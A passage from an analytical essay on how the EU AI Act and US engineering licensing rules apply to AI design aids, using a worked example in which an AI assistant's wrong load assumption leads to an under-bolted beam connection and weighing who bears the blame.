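The original wording, "to their best extent", already left room for companies that tried and fell short, so the website *Digital Omnibus on AI* overstates the change when it describes it as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. But the amendment removes any suggestion that a company has to find out how much its staff know. Either way, AI literacy means knowing about AI, so an engineer could understand exactly how language models go wrong and still not know whether a bolt would hold.

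### Which tools the Act covers, and when

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second is that its use is listed in Annex III. National Law Review gives the example of critical infrastructure, a category that includes safety components used in managing road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

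The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The term now excludes AI used only for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A wrong connection design could endanger health and safety, but a design program does not become a component of the building, and Annex I does not cover buildings. Most design aids therefore probably fall outside the high-risk category, as the table shows.

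| Tool | Probable status | Oversight rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI that shuts off a gas supply when it detects danger | High-risk, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component in a lift, where an outside body must assess the lift | High-risk, Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component in factory machinery | Can be high-risk, but Article 14 does not apply directly | Depends on changes to the machinery law |
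| AI assistant that recommends or checks a building's connections | Not high-risk | Only the literacy duty applies |
| Conventional finite-element program | Probably not an AI system under the Act | None |

An expert system such as SACON would not be exempt merely because its technology is old, since the amendment lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types of AI that outside assessors may apply to examine. But SACON advised on analysis, so it would count as a design aid.

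A critiquing system might also avoid being classed as high-risk where an adviser would not. A system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only improves the result of work a person has already completed. A program that comments on a water engineer's finished plan could qualify, although its provider would have to document why. This exception is sensible, given the evidence that critics may cause fewer errors than advisers.

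These classifications are uncertain. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on the subject, and the final guidelines could classify doubtful cases differently.

The dates in the table are later than the Act's original ones, which were 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. A main reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of these standards, on quality management, in October 2026.

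As of December 2026, engineering firms in the EU must support their staff's AI literacy, but the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. After the new dates, they will generally not apply to a system that was already on the market unless its design changes significantly.

### One connection under a senior engineer's seal

Suppose a junior engineer at a US firm is working on the bolted connections at the ends of an 8-metre steel beam. The beam carries a plant room, with a design load of 100 kilonewtons per metre. An AI assistant checks the connections but uses the office floors' load of 50 kilonewtons per metre. It calculates a force of 200 kilonewtons at each end and approves three bolts per connection, which can carry 90 kilonewtons each. The true force at each end is 400 kilonewtons, and the three bolts can carry only 270. The junior engineer accepts the check, and the drawing goes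 out under a senior engineer's seal.

Anyone who multiplied 100 by 8 and halved the result could have found the error. The junior can do the arithmetic, but she would first have to suspect the load. If the assistant has always read the loads for her, she may never have learned that plant rooms carry heavier loads than offices. The senior engineer knows this, but he may have had 200 connections to approve that week and never looked at this one. Running the assistant again would probably repeat the mistake. A second engineer who started from the floor plans would have had the best chance of noticing it.

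The licensing board would examine the senior engineer's conduct, because his seal is on the drawing. If he signed without supervising the work, he broke the rule on responsible charge, whether or not the bolts were strong enough. If he had agreed the design method with the junior, reviewed her work as it progressed, checked a sample of the connections himself and kept records, he might well have satisfied the rule, even though the beam would still have had too few bolts. The junior has no licence, but she could lose her job.

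If someone is hurt or the client has to pay for repairs, a court would normally ask whether the engineers took the care that a reasonably competent engineer would take. A firm is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and the senior engineer may also be personally liable, depending on the state. Blaming the software is unlikely to help much when the profession's guidance requires an independent check.

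The software's maker often disclaims responsibility in the licence agreement. An injured person in the EU may have a better claim against the maker, because a revised product liability directive treats software as a product. The directive is due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

US engineers must normally pass two examinations and gain several years of experience to get a licence under the NCEES model rules. After that, they must keep up their competence, but the rules count hours of activity instead of testing ability. The qualifying activities, reproduced in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), include courses, webinars, conference talks, published papers, patents, and visits to schools to promote the profession. An engineer could therefore meet the requirement every year without checking a design for mistakes.

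The junior has probably not taken the second examination yet. Her experience is supposed to be "progressive", with growing responsibility, and to show that she can apply engineering principles to practical problems. A board could reasonably refuse to count years spent approving an assistant's results, but it would have to learn from her supervisors that she had spent them this way.

In an EU country, the firm would have to support the junior's AI literacy, but Article 14 of the AI Act would probably never apply to the assistant. Even for a high-risk system, the Act requires the overseer to be competent but doesn't prescribe a test of competence or any practice to maintain it.

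### Blame and ability

Critics of such rules could argue as follows:

1. Making a person responsible for errors prevents them only if that person can find them.
2. Finding them takes knowledge, practice and time, which depend largely on the employer.
3. The rules make the engineer answer for the result without requiring the employer to provide enough practice or time.
4. Where an engineer lacks these, the rules settle who takes the blame but do little to prevent the error.

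Woods had similar doubts about people who filter an expert system's advice. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish later used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is responsible without real control and takes the blame when a system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

The reply is that liability gives firms a reason to provide training that the rules do not prescribe. A firm that expects to pay for errors will want staff who can find them, and it knows better than a regulator what training they need. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), from the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of the US association of engineering firms, similarly concludes that AI requires firms to manage "organizational capability" as well as technology. The NCSEA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Program* offers structural engineering firms a sample AI policy, so at least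 some of the profession is trying to help firms with this.

A personal seal also helps an engineer stop work, which the critics overlook. An engineer who could lose a licence has a strong reason to refuse to sign, and a firm cannot easily issue the drawings without a signature. The inspectors who noticed the sagging joints at Hartford had no such power.

How well the incentive works depends on the sums involved. Suppose regular practice in hand checks would cost a firm 20,000 dollars a year and cut its annual chance of missing a serious error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. If such an error costs the firm 2 million dollars, the practice saves 10,000 dollars a year on average, and a firm that looked only at its costs would not pay for it. The same firm would pay for it if the error cost 5 million dollars, because the average saving would then be 25,000 dollars a year.

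Insurance weakens this incentive, because the firm pays a premium instead of most of the loss. The incentive remains only if the insurer charges less to firms whose engineers can check. The guide to Article 4 reports that insurers are beginning to require evidence of AI literacy. That is a start, but AI literacy would not have helped anyone notice the missing bolts.

Firms also rarely know their chance of missing an error, because safety margins hide most mistakes. Liability is a strong incentive to avoid dangers people can see, but fading skill is hard to see without testing, so the critics seem to have the stronger argument here. Their objection would be weaker if the rules also required firms to find out whether the engineers who check designs can still catch errors.

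Such a rule would not need a new institution. NCEES already maintains banks of examination questions, and under its model rules engineers earn credit towards their annual hours for writing them. The council could also give credit for reviewing a set of finished designs, some produced by AI, that contain planted errors, and tell each engineer privately which errors they missed. If experienced engineers found nearly all the errors, the boards could leave the present rules alone.
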